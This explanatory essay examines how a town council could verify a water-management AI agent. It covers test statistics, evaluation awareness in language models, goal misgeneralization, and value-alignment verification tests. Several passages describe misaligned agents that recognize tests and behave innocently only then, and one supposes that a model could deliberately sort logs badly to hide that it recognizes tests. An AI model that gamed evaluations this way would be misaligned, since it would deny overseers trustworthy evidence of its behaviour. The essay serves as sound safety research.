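After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely different failure rates seemed before the trials.

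If each supervised day counts as a trial, the water agent's 1,095 days without a failure put its failure rate below 0.27% a day. At that rate, it would break a limit on about ten days in the coming decade. Suppose the council wants 95% confidence that the chance of even one failure in ten years is below 1%. Each trial is then a decade, so the agent would need 300 decades, or 3,000 years, without a failure.

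The assumption that the agent is equally likely to fail on every trial matters even more than the number of trials. The three supervised years were wet, so they contain 1,095 trials in wet weather and none in a drought. The failure rate in a drought could still be as high as 100%. The record also stops applying if the agent's supplier installs a new model in the fourth year.

### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

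Aircraft engineers have met this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

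Butler and Finelli then looked at ways to avoid all this testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

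Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers cannot confirm independence by testing either, because failures that rarely coincide would take just as long to observe. The town would have the same problem if it ran three water agents and followed the majority, especially if all three used the same language model.

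The failure rate could also change over time, as it would for an agent whose rule tells it to behave differently after a certain date. Engineers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each moment they care about, which requires even more testing.

Software engineers generally accept these limits. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

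For a water supply, the council might accept a higher failure rate, such as one in a million per day, and a system that makes decisions less often is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, even the one-in-a-billion requirement takes only about 1.3 years of testing. If the water agent makes one decision a day and a simulated day takes a second, the 3 million simulated days needed would take about 35 days to run. That is feasible, but the bound would apply to real days only if the simulator is realistic and the agent behaves the same way in simulation as in real use.

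### What a passed test is worth

The failure-rate calculation counts only whether the agent fails and leaves out the possibility that a misaligned agent would also pass. To account for this, the council needs three numbers: how likely it thought misalignment was before the test, how often an aligned agent passes, and how often a misaligned one does.

Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 100 are misaligned, and a simulated drought that every aligned agent passes. If a misaligned agent passes 5% of the time, 905 agents pass and 5 of them are misaligned. A pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to 5/905, or 0.55%. If a misaligned agent passes 98% of the time, 998 agents pass and 98 of them are misaligned, so the chance is still 9.8%. If *q* is the chance that a misaligned agent passes, the general formula is:

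P(misaligned | passed) = 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

| Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Chance that an agent is misaligned after passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 10% |

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence by the likelihood ratio, which here is the aligned agent's chance of passing divided by the misaligned agent's. This ratio is 20 in the top row of the table and only 1.02 in the 98% row.

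How much more tests help depends on whether a misaligned agent's results are independent from one test to the next. Suppose a misaligned agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 300 tests, independently. Its chance of passing them all is 0.2%, so a clean record reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.03%. But suppose instead that 98% of misaligned agents recognize this kind of test every time, and the other 2% never recognize it and eventually fail a test. The chance of misalignment after 300 passes is then 9.8%, the same as after one. The failure-rate bound is about 1% in both cases, because it depends only on how the agent behaves in tests.

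Passing a check can even be evidence of misalignment. If aligned agents make honest mistakes and pass 90% of the time, while misaligned agents take care and pass 98% of the time, a pass raises a 10% chance of misalignment to 10.8%.

A misaligned agent might nearly always pass for two main reasons. The test may never include a case where the agent's goal and the intended one require different actions, as in the wet years. The agent then passes without deception, because its goal happened to coincide with the right one in training (goal misgeneralization). Or the agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A simulated drought deals with the first problem, but may cause the second if the agent can tell that the drought is simulated.

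### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Language models can often tell an evaluation from real use. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of language models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

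The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83, though it has released newer models since. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

Small choices in the method affect these scores. A set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. The scores also depend on which model produced the records of real use. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's work as the least like a test. A comparison that ignores the source of the records can rank the models in the wrong order.

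The 2025 measurements that Li and colleagues cite also suggest that models can recognize when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found recognition scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks. The score for agents is the closer comparison for the town. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs of its tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives a minimum.

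Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test, not whether they behave differently because of it. They cite other experiments, from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals associated with awareness of a test, and models' behaviour on safety-related tasks changed. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, by the advocacy institute MIRI, summarizes a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues as finding that models that know they are being tested act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail.

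None of this gives the council a value for *q*. A recognition score of 0.89 does not mean that a misaligned agent passes 89% of tests. An agent that is unsure whether it is being tested can misbehave only when it is nearly certain that the situation is real. It would miss some opportunities to misbehave but pass almost every test. A *q* of 98% is therefore possible even with imperfect recognition, although nobody has shown that it is typical of current agents.

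To find out whether its simulated drought is easy to recognize, the council can mix logs from the simulation with logs from ordinary working days and ask the model behind the agent to sort them. If the model sorts them easily, perhaps because simulated meters never jam, the engineers can make the simulation more realistic and try again. Li and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of recognition score with the results of every safety evaluation. A high score is a good reason to discount a pass, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model can't recognize the simulation, because a model could hide its ability by sorting the logs badly on purpose. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models answered honestly.

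## Predicting what the agent will do in new conditions

If you know that a friend hates getting wet and that she expects rain, you can predict that she will take an umbrella, even in a city she has never visited. The council would like to predict what the water agent will do in a drought in the same way. It has seen the agent only during three wet years, but if it could work out from those years what the agent wants and what the agent believes about water, it could predict how the agent would act in a drought.

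### What past choices reveal about future ones

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well any observer could predict an agent's decisions in new conditions. They assume that the agent has a causal world model, which predicts what happens when something is changed as well as when it is only observed, and that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer cannot see the model, only the situations the agent met, its decisions and the results.

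They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that for every decision, its world model gives the same probabilities of results as the environment in which the observer watched it. A grounded water agent is right about how often buying water keeps the taps running in wet years. But two world models can match on everything that happened in wet years and still give different predictions of what would happen if someone changed the conditions.

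The main theorem is about changes that hold something at a fixed value. Suppose a new dam upstream keeps the town's reservoir below 40% all year. In the past, a low reservoir came with hot, dry weather and high demand for water. Now the reservoir will be low in cool, wet months too, and nobody has seen how well buying water works under those conditions.

The agent is weakly predictable in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better under every world model that fits what she saw. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for the council, which needs to know that the agent will not cut off the hillside districts but can wait to see which acceptable option it chooses.

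To find out whether the agent will prefer decision *a* to decision *b*, let *Y* be 1 if a decision succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *z* be the new condition. The observer sorts the past cases into two groups:

- In some cases, *z* already held. She knows how often each decision succeeded in these, and so does a grounded agent.
- In the others, *z* did not hold. Nobody has seen what would have happened in these cases with *z* in place, so the agent could believe anything about them. At worst for *a*, it believes that *a* would fail in all of them and *b* would succeed in all of them.

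The preference gap is the agent's expected utility for *a* minus its expected utility for *b*. In the worst case it is:

lowest gap = *P_a*(*z*, *Y* = 1) + *P_b*(*z*, *Y* = 0) − 1

The first term is the share of all past cases with decision *a* in which *z* held and *a* succeeded. The second is the share of cases with decision *b* in which *z* held and *b* failed. If the result is above zero, the agent must prefer *a*, and the observer can rule out *b*.

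The full theorem allows for utilities between 0 and 1, and for the context *c*, which is whatever the agent can see before it decides, such as the month. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions:

*E_a*[*Y* | *c*, *z*] *P_a*(*c*, *z*) / (*P_a*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P_a*(*z*)) − (*E_b*[*Y* | *c*, *z*] *P_b*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P_b*(*z*)) / (*P_b*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P_b*(*z*)) > 0

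The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from *a*, and the second is the highest it could expect from *b*. The term 1 − *P*(*z*) is the share of past cases in which the new condition did not hold. The "only if" means that when the inequality fails for every pair, each decision is the best one according to some world model that fits the observations, or at least no worse than any given rival, so a better analysis of the same observations would not help.

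### One choice that stays open and one that does not

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Types 1 and 4 naturally have blood pressure at level 1. The agent has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. A hospital wants to use the agent for patients taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

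Two world models, A and B, both fit everything the agent has seen:

| | Who recovers with treatment 0 | Who recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients, both models | Types 3 and 4 (40%) | Types 1, 2 and 4 (60%) |
| With the second drug, model A | Type 4 (20%) | Types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) |
| With the second drug, model B | Types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Types 1 and 4 (40%) |

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the second drug does not change these types' blood pressure. They differ on the other three types, whom nobody has seen at level 1. An agent with model A will choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B will choose treatment 0.

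The formula gives the same answer. Treatment 1 succeeded at level 1 in 40% of cases, and treatment 0 failed at level 1 in 20%. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is the gap in model B. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

For example, a water agent might have worked for a town in a dry region where the reservoir was below 40% in 90% of the recorded months when the agent bought water, and in 90% of those when it waited for rain. In those low months, buying always kept every household above 50 litres a day, and waiting always failed. If a new dam then holds the reservoir below 40% all year, the agent expects buying to succeed at least 90% of the time and waiting to succeed at most 10% of the time, whatever it believes about the other 10% of months. The gap in favour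 of buying is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the observer can rule out waiting.

If the new condition held in a share *p* of past cases under both decisions, the possible values of the gap span 2(1 − *p*), which is 1.2 for the medical agent and 0.2 for the agent in the dry region. Past behaviour therefore constrains future choices in proportion to how often the agent has already met the new condition. If *p* is a half or less, the observer cannot rule out either decision, even if one always succeeded and the other always failed. The first town's reservoir was never below 40% in the three wet years, so *p* is 0 and the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

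The council could raise *p* by holding the reservoir low for some months while the agent is still supervised and staff are ready to buy water. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent grounded in several environments gives tighter bounds than watching it in one.

### What the result assumes

The theorem requires exact knowledge of what will change. If the agent learns only that the rainfall will be different, not how, the observer can't rule anything out, whatever the agent did before. Partial information helps a little. Suppose the hospital moves the medical agent to older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% before, but nobody knows why. For patients at level 1, the lowest gaps are then about −0.55 and −1. The observer also needs past cases of each decision. The water agent never cut a district's supply in the wet years, so the council has no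 results to enter for that decision.

Real agents are only roughly grounded and do not always choose the best option. If the medical agent's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent detects a difference between two decisions only when it exceeds some amount *λ*, the lowest gap has to be above *λ* instead of zero. The agent in the dry region would pass both stricter tests by a wide margin.

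It would not pass if the observer were unsure what the agent wants. So far she has known the agent's utility. Suppose instead that the agent pursues a substitute goal, and she knows only that at least 90% of real successes count as successes under that goal. The medical agent's lowest gaps fall to −0.64 and −0.82. For the agent in the dry region, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and she can no longer rule out that it will wait. She knows that the agent values most successes, but not how it values failures, which it might like just as much. If at least 90% of failures also count as failures under its goal, the gap rises to 0.81 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. If she knows nothing about how its goal relates to the town's, every lowest gap is −1.

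### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent trained to serve a goal may not pursue that goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known demonstration, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses as its example. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

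This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that fell into the first pit would have shown a failure of capability instead. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the behaviour is more probable for an agent that is optimizing some reward or for a policy that is optimizing nothing. They call it goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly on the intended goal and its behaviour is more probable for an agent optimizing some reward. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a confused one because it uses its skills to pursue that goal.

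An agent can skilfully pursue the wrong goal in new conditions only if its training was varied enough to teach skills that work elsewhere, and another goal matched the intended one during training but differs from it in the new conditions. Both are common. In one maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Their training didn't show whether the goal was a colour or a shape, and they chose the gem 89% of the time.

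A few training cases in which the goals differ can greatly affect which one an agent pursues. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the right-hand fifth of each level, and those agents found coins anywhere in a level.

The share of training levels that must separate the right goal from a wrong one varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three small grid worlds. In two of them, the agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The researchers also proved that training can fail to correct the wrong goal when these levels are too rare. Suppose scores run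 from 0 to 1 and training stops at a policy whose average score is within *ε* of the best possible. If the levels that separate the goals make up no more than *ε* of the training, a policy that fails in all of them can still meet that threshold.

One remedy for an agent learning the wrong goal is to have an adversary choose the training levels with the greatest regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior, so it gets more training on those levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, this worked when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's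 own attempts. The method also depends on developers being able to create levels where the goals lead to different behavior and score them correctly.

These percentages come from small games, so the town cannot apply them directly to its own agent. It can ask the agent's supplier how many of the simulated years in training included a drought that forced the agent to choose between keeping the reservoir high and giving every district enough water.

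### Predicting goals from training history

The supplier knows more than the council about how the agent acquired its goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue. The researchers trained 298 agents, each through its own pipeline of one or two rounds. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and many then learned to find a second one. In 190 pipelines, training also included a distractor, an object that brought no reward. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 276 different pairs, some with colours or shapes the agent had never met in training.

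The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, even though their training did not require any preference between them. Brown and Young used the Boltzmann model of choice to score each object for each agent. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Because these predictions are based on an agent's other choices, the method requires watching the agent in the new mazes first.

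Early training goals left lasting preferences. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a cross favoured blue things and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the cross did. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature.

To predict these effects from the training history alone, Brown and Young simulate how the value of each feature changes during training. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object as a whole is valuable enough, and then stops. Suppose that all features learn equally fast, start at 0 and do not affect one another, and that training stops when the goal object has a value of 1:

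| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the agent starts its second round with a value of 0.5 for red, so the value of the red cross has to rise by only another 0.5, which is split equally between red and cross. Training never lowers the value of the diamond, so after the second round the agent values diamonds more than crosses, even though it has just been learning to find a cross.

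The full method fits 57 numbers shared by all the agents, including how quickly each feature gains value and how learning about one feature affects others. Shapes had more influence than colours, and crosses had the most. Fitted to all the agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.03% when the researchers excluded runs that ended without reaching either object. A version that used only the last round of training scored 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures, so the earlier round mattered. The order of the rounds mattered less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full method. When the researchers held back a quarter of the pipelines and predicted those, the average error hardly changed.

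This is good evidence that goals can be predicted from training, at least in a simple setting. All the agents had the same kind of network and learned by the same algorithm, with one run for each pipeline and at most two rounds of training. Their goals could also be broken down into colours and shapes. But a language-model agent goes through many stages of training, most of them on text, and a goal such as treating districts fairly has no obvious list of features.

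### Tests on language models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models, which had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested the models on cases in which the motives conflicted. In the main experiment, which used GLM-4.5-Air, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. As in the mazes, earlier training determined how the models resolved an ambiguity in the later examples.

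This effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as before. In the mazes, early preferences survived a full second round of training. One likely reason is that training an agent to find a cross did not usually penalize it for preferring diamonds, while the 164 examples directly contradicted the charter. The early training also differed, since the maze agents learned from rewards and the language models learned from documents.

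The later training method mattered too. In a different model, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34% when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the models did reason in writing, they sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the more profitable ship anyway. Someone who had the documents but did not know the later training method would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

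Other experiments find smaller or less regular effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data. After all later training, the model gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time if these documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had appeared only at the end. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied goals that come from instructions instead of training. Agents spent 15 steps maximizing profit before the researchers told them to minimize emissions instead. Models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched at once, but other families varied widely. The council therefore cannot assume that a result for one supplier's model will hold for another's.

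Predicting a language model's behaviour is much easier in familiar conditions than in new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write its own. They measured how often the new answers contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and used these rates to forecast the rates after release. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

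The forecasts for GPT-5.4, the most recent of these models, were no better on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same, mainly because many of them barely changed. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, including tools that behaved differently, and think that better engineering could reduce many of these errors.

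The council could use the same method when the supplier offers a new model for the water agent. Engineers would replay the control-room logs from the three supervised years, have the new model make each decision, and count how often it broke a limit. The count would be a reasonable forecast for another wet year. To learn how the model would behave in a drought, they would need logs from a town that has been through one, but that town would have different pipes and a different reservoir.

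## Testing the agent's values with a short set of questions

The council has no record of the agent in a drought, but it can describe one and ask the agent what it would do, or which of two outcomes it would prefer. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed a "driver's test" of this kind. Just as a driving examiner watches a learner on a few well-chosen manoeuvres rather than on every road, people would write one short test that they could use to check whether any agent's behaviour will fit their values.

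Such a test would fill a gap in earlier methods. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns what a person values while working with that person. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that the robot's policy should eventually match those values, but that the method gives no way to check whether it has.

### What counts as aligned

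Brown and colleagues define values by a reward function *R*, which gives every state of the world a score. The value of a policy in state *s* is the total score it can expect from then on, with later scores counting for less:

*V*(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + …], starting from *s*₀ = *s*.

The discount factor *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. An agent's policy is *ε*-value aligned if, under the people's reward function, its value in every state is at most *ε* below that of an optimal policy. If *ε* is 0, the agent is exactly aligned.

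The words "whatever the state" make this definition demanding. Suppose the best policy would earn 100 points from any state, and the council sets *ε* at 5. An agent that earns 99 points from a full reservoir but 60 from a nearly empty one is misaligned, even if the reservoir has never been nearly empty.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

If the council asked for the agent's reward function and compared it with the town's, it would reject many good agents, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every score, for example, does not change which policy is best.

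A second idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The council could work out the best policy for the town and pass any agent whose reward function is in that policy's set. But the set always includes the reward function that scores every state zero, because every policy is optimal under it. An agent with that function would pass, even though it would have no reason to prefer the town's policy to one that drains the reservoir.

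Brown and colleagues therefore reverse the requirement, so that an agent passes only if every policy that is optimal under its own reward function is also optimal under the people's reward function. They call the set of reward functions that meet this requirement the aligned reward set.

To find the set, they assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about a state. The value of an action is then a weighted sum too, using the total of each feature that the action leads to. Suppose the water agent has three options in a dry week:

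| Action | Water for households | Water kept in the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: open all the valves | 1 | 0 |
| *b*: shut off the hillside | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: use a leaking main | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The town gives the two features weights of 2 and 1, so *a* is worth 2, *b* is worth 1 and *c* is worth 1.2. An agent with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ is certain to choose *a* if it meets two conditions:

- *a* beats *b*, so *w*₁ > *w*₂;
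- *a* beats *c*, so *w*₁ > 0.4*w*₁ + 0.4*w*₂, or 0.6*w*₁ > 0.4*w*₂.

| Agent's weights | Does *a* beat *b*? | Does *a* beat *c*? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Yes | Yes | *a* |
| (1, 1.2) | No | Yes | *b* |
| (−2, −2.1) | Yes | No | *c* |
| (0, 0) | No | No | Any |

The first agent gives more weight to the reservoir relative to households than the town does, but it still makes the right choice. The second would shut off the hillside. The third dislikes both kinds of water, so it prefers the option that loses some.

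On a graph of *w*₁ against *w*₂, the points that meet each condition lie on one side of a line, a region called a half-space. The agent passes if its weights lie where the half-spaces overlap. Weights on a line fail because they produce a tie. With weights of (1, 1), for instance, *a* and *b* tie, so the agent might choose *b*. The all-zero agent fails for the same reason.

A task with many steps has one such condition for each combination of a state, a best action in that state and a worse action. The condition compares the feature totals that result from taking each action once and then following the people's best policy. Brown and colleagues prove that an agent that meets every condition is exactly aligned. Such an agent does strictly worse under its own reward whenever it departs from the people's best actions, so the people's policy is optimal for the agent too, and none of its optimal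 policies includes such a departure.

An aligned agent can still fail the test. Suppose the town would be equally happy with a borehole to the north or to the south, and would prefer either to no borehole. An agent that ranks the northern borehole first, no borehole second and the southern borehole last will always choose an option the town considers best. But it fails the test because it doesn't prefer the southern borehole to no borehole.

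Many of the conditions are redundant. If the council already knew that the agent gave household water a positive weight, *w*₁ > *w*₂ would guarantee the other condition. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find and remove redundant conditions, so a test that covers many states can shrink to a few questions.

### What to ask the agent

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning it always takes an action with the highest value under its own reward function, and that it uses the same features as the people testing it. Under these assumptions, four kinds of question allow exact verification. In the table, *k* is the number of features and *d* is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

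| Question to the agent | How the tester uses the answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| What weight do you give each feature? | Checks the conditions directly | 1 |
| What score do you give this state? | Solves equations for the weights | At most *k* |
| What total do you expect from this state, or after this action? | Subtracts totals to get the scores of single states, then solves for the weights | At most *k*(*d* + 1) |
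| Which of these two histories do you prefer? | Treats each answer as a half-space | Grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required |

With ten features and actions that can lead to five states, the first three kinds need at most 1, 10 and 60 questions.

Asking an agent "What would you do in this state?" cannot establish that it is exactly aligned if testers know nothing else about how it chooses. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions is enough in that case. An agent that chooses partly at random could happen to give the right answer every time.

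People can observe the actions of almost any agent, however, while few agents can report a reward function. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing the states to ask about:

- "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average one;
- states from the demonstrations that would best teach the people's reward function to a learner;
- states that correspond to the non-redundant conditions.

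### Results in grids and a driving simulator

In one small grid, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a green square and lost 1 for each white square and 50 for each water square. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent. One checked that it preferred going to the green square over wandering across white ones, and the other that it preferred crossing white squares over crossing water.

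The researchers then generated random grids of different sizes, with 50 grids and 50 sampled reward functions for each setting. Asking for weights or preferences produced no errors. When they asked for actions, the test based on teaching demonstrations was almost always right but occasionally passed a misaligned agent. The test based on non-redundant conditions used fewer questions but passed misaligned agents more often. The critical-state test needed far more questions, and the number increased with grid size even when the reward function was no more complicated.

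In these grids, the tester knew the correct reward function exactly. The council doesn't, and neither do most people, so Brown and colleagues also tried building a test from preferences. In a driving simulator, a program compared pairs of short drives according to a hidden reward function. The researchers turned its answers into a test, leaving out questions where the two drives seemed to differ by less than *ε*. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 comparisons.

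That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on a longer list of questions, drawn from more than 1,000. The six-question test therefore predicted whether a reward function would agree on the longer list, not whether it would lead to good driving.

When the researchers used their own preferences instead of the program's, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had tried to make about half of the reward functions aligned, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They judged whether each reward function was aligned by whether a single drive seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. For the water agent, those situations would include the drought. With a low *ε*, aligned agents failed on questions where the two drives were almost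 equally good, while a high *ε* removed so many questions that more misaligned agents passed.

### Two environments for an infinite family

A test written for today's water system may not apply once the town connects its new borehole. Brown and colleagues prove that watching an agent in two specially designed environments can verify its values for every environment with the same states and the same human reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. The result does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

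The tester first rescales the people's reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a half-full reservoir scores 0.6, and the tester will accept an error of 0.05. In both environments, the agent can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with probability *α*, and otherwise to the worst.

1. In the first environment, *α* is 0.55 for the half-full reservoir. Staying is worth more than the gamble, so the agent should stay.
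2. In the second, *α* is 0.65, so the agent should gamble.

An agent that does both must score the half-full reservoir between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale. The tester sets the odds for every other state in the same way, so the agent's decisions show whether its whole reward function is within 0.05 of the people's.

An error of *δ* at each step adds up to at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*) over the whole future. The agent could undervalue the people's best policy and overvalue its own by that amount each, so it can lose at most 2*δ*/(1 − *γ*). If *γ* is 0.99, a perfect score at every step adds up to 100, and an error of 0.05 at each step can lose 10 of those points. To limit the loss to 1 point, the tester would have to accept an error of at most 0.005.

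Even with only two environments, the agent has to make a decision for every state in each one, so a million states would require about two million decisions. Nobody can build a reservoir that jumps at random from half full to ideal, so the tester would have to simulate or describe such gambles.

The proof also has a gap, because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest scores, which is zero for an agent that scores every state the same. Such an agent has no preference between staying and gambling, so it could give all the right answers by chance and then do anything in the town. The tester has to rule out this agent separately.

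### Does a language model meet the assumptions?

If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, its answers to a few questions are little help in predicting its other choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that large language models' preferences are largely consistent. They asked 23 models to choose between two options at a time, drawn from 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the town's votes on plans A, B and C.

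Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. If the water agent prefers 60 litres a day for everyone to a 1% cut in bills, it should also prefer 70 litres to the same cut. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model would never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one from the same ladder.

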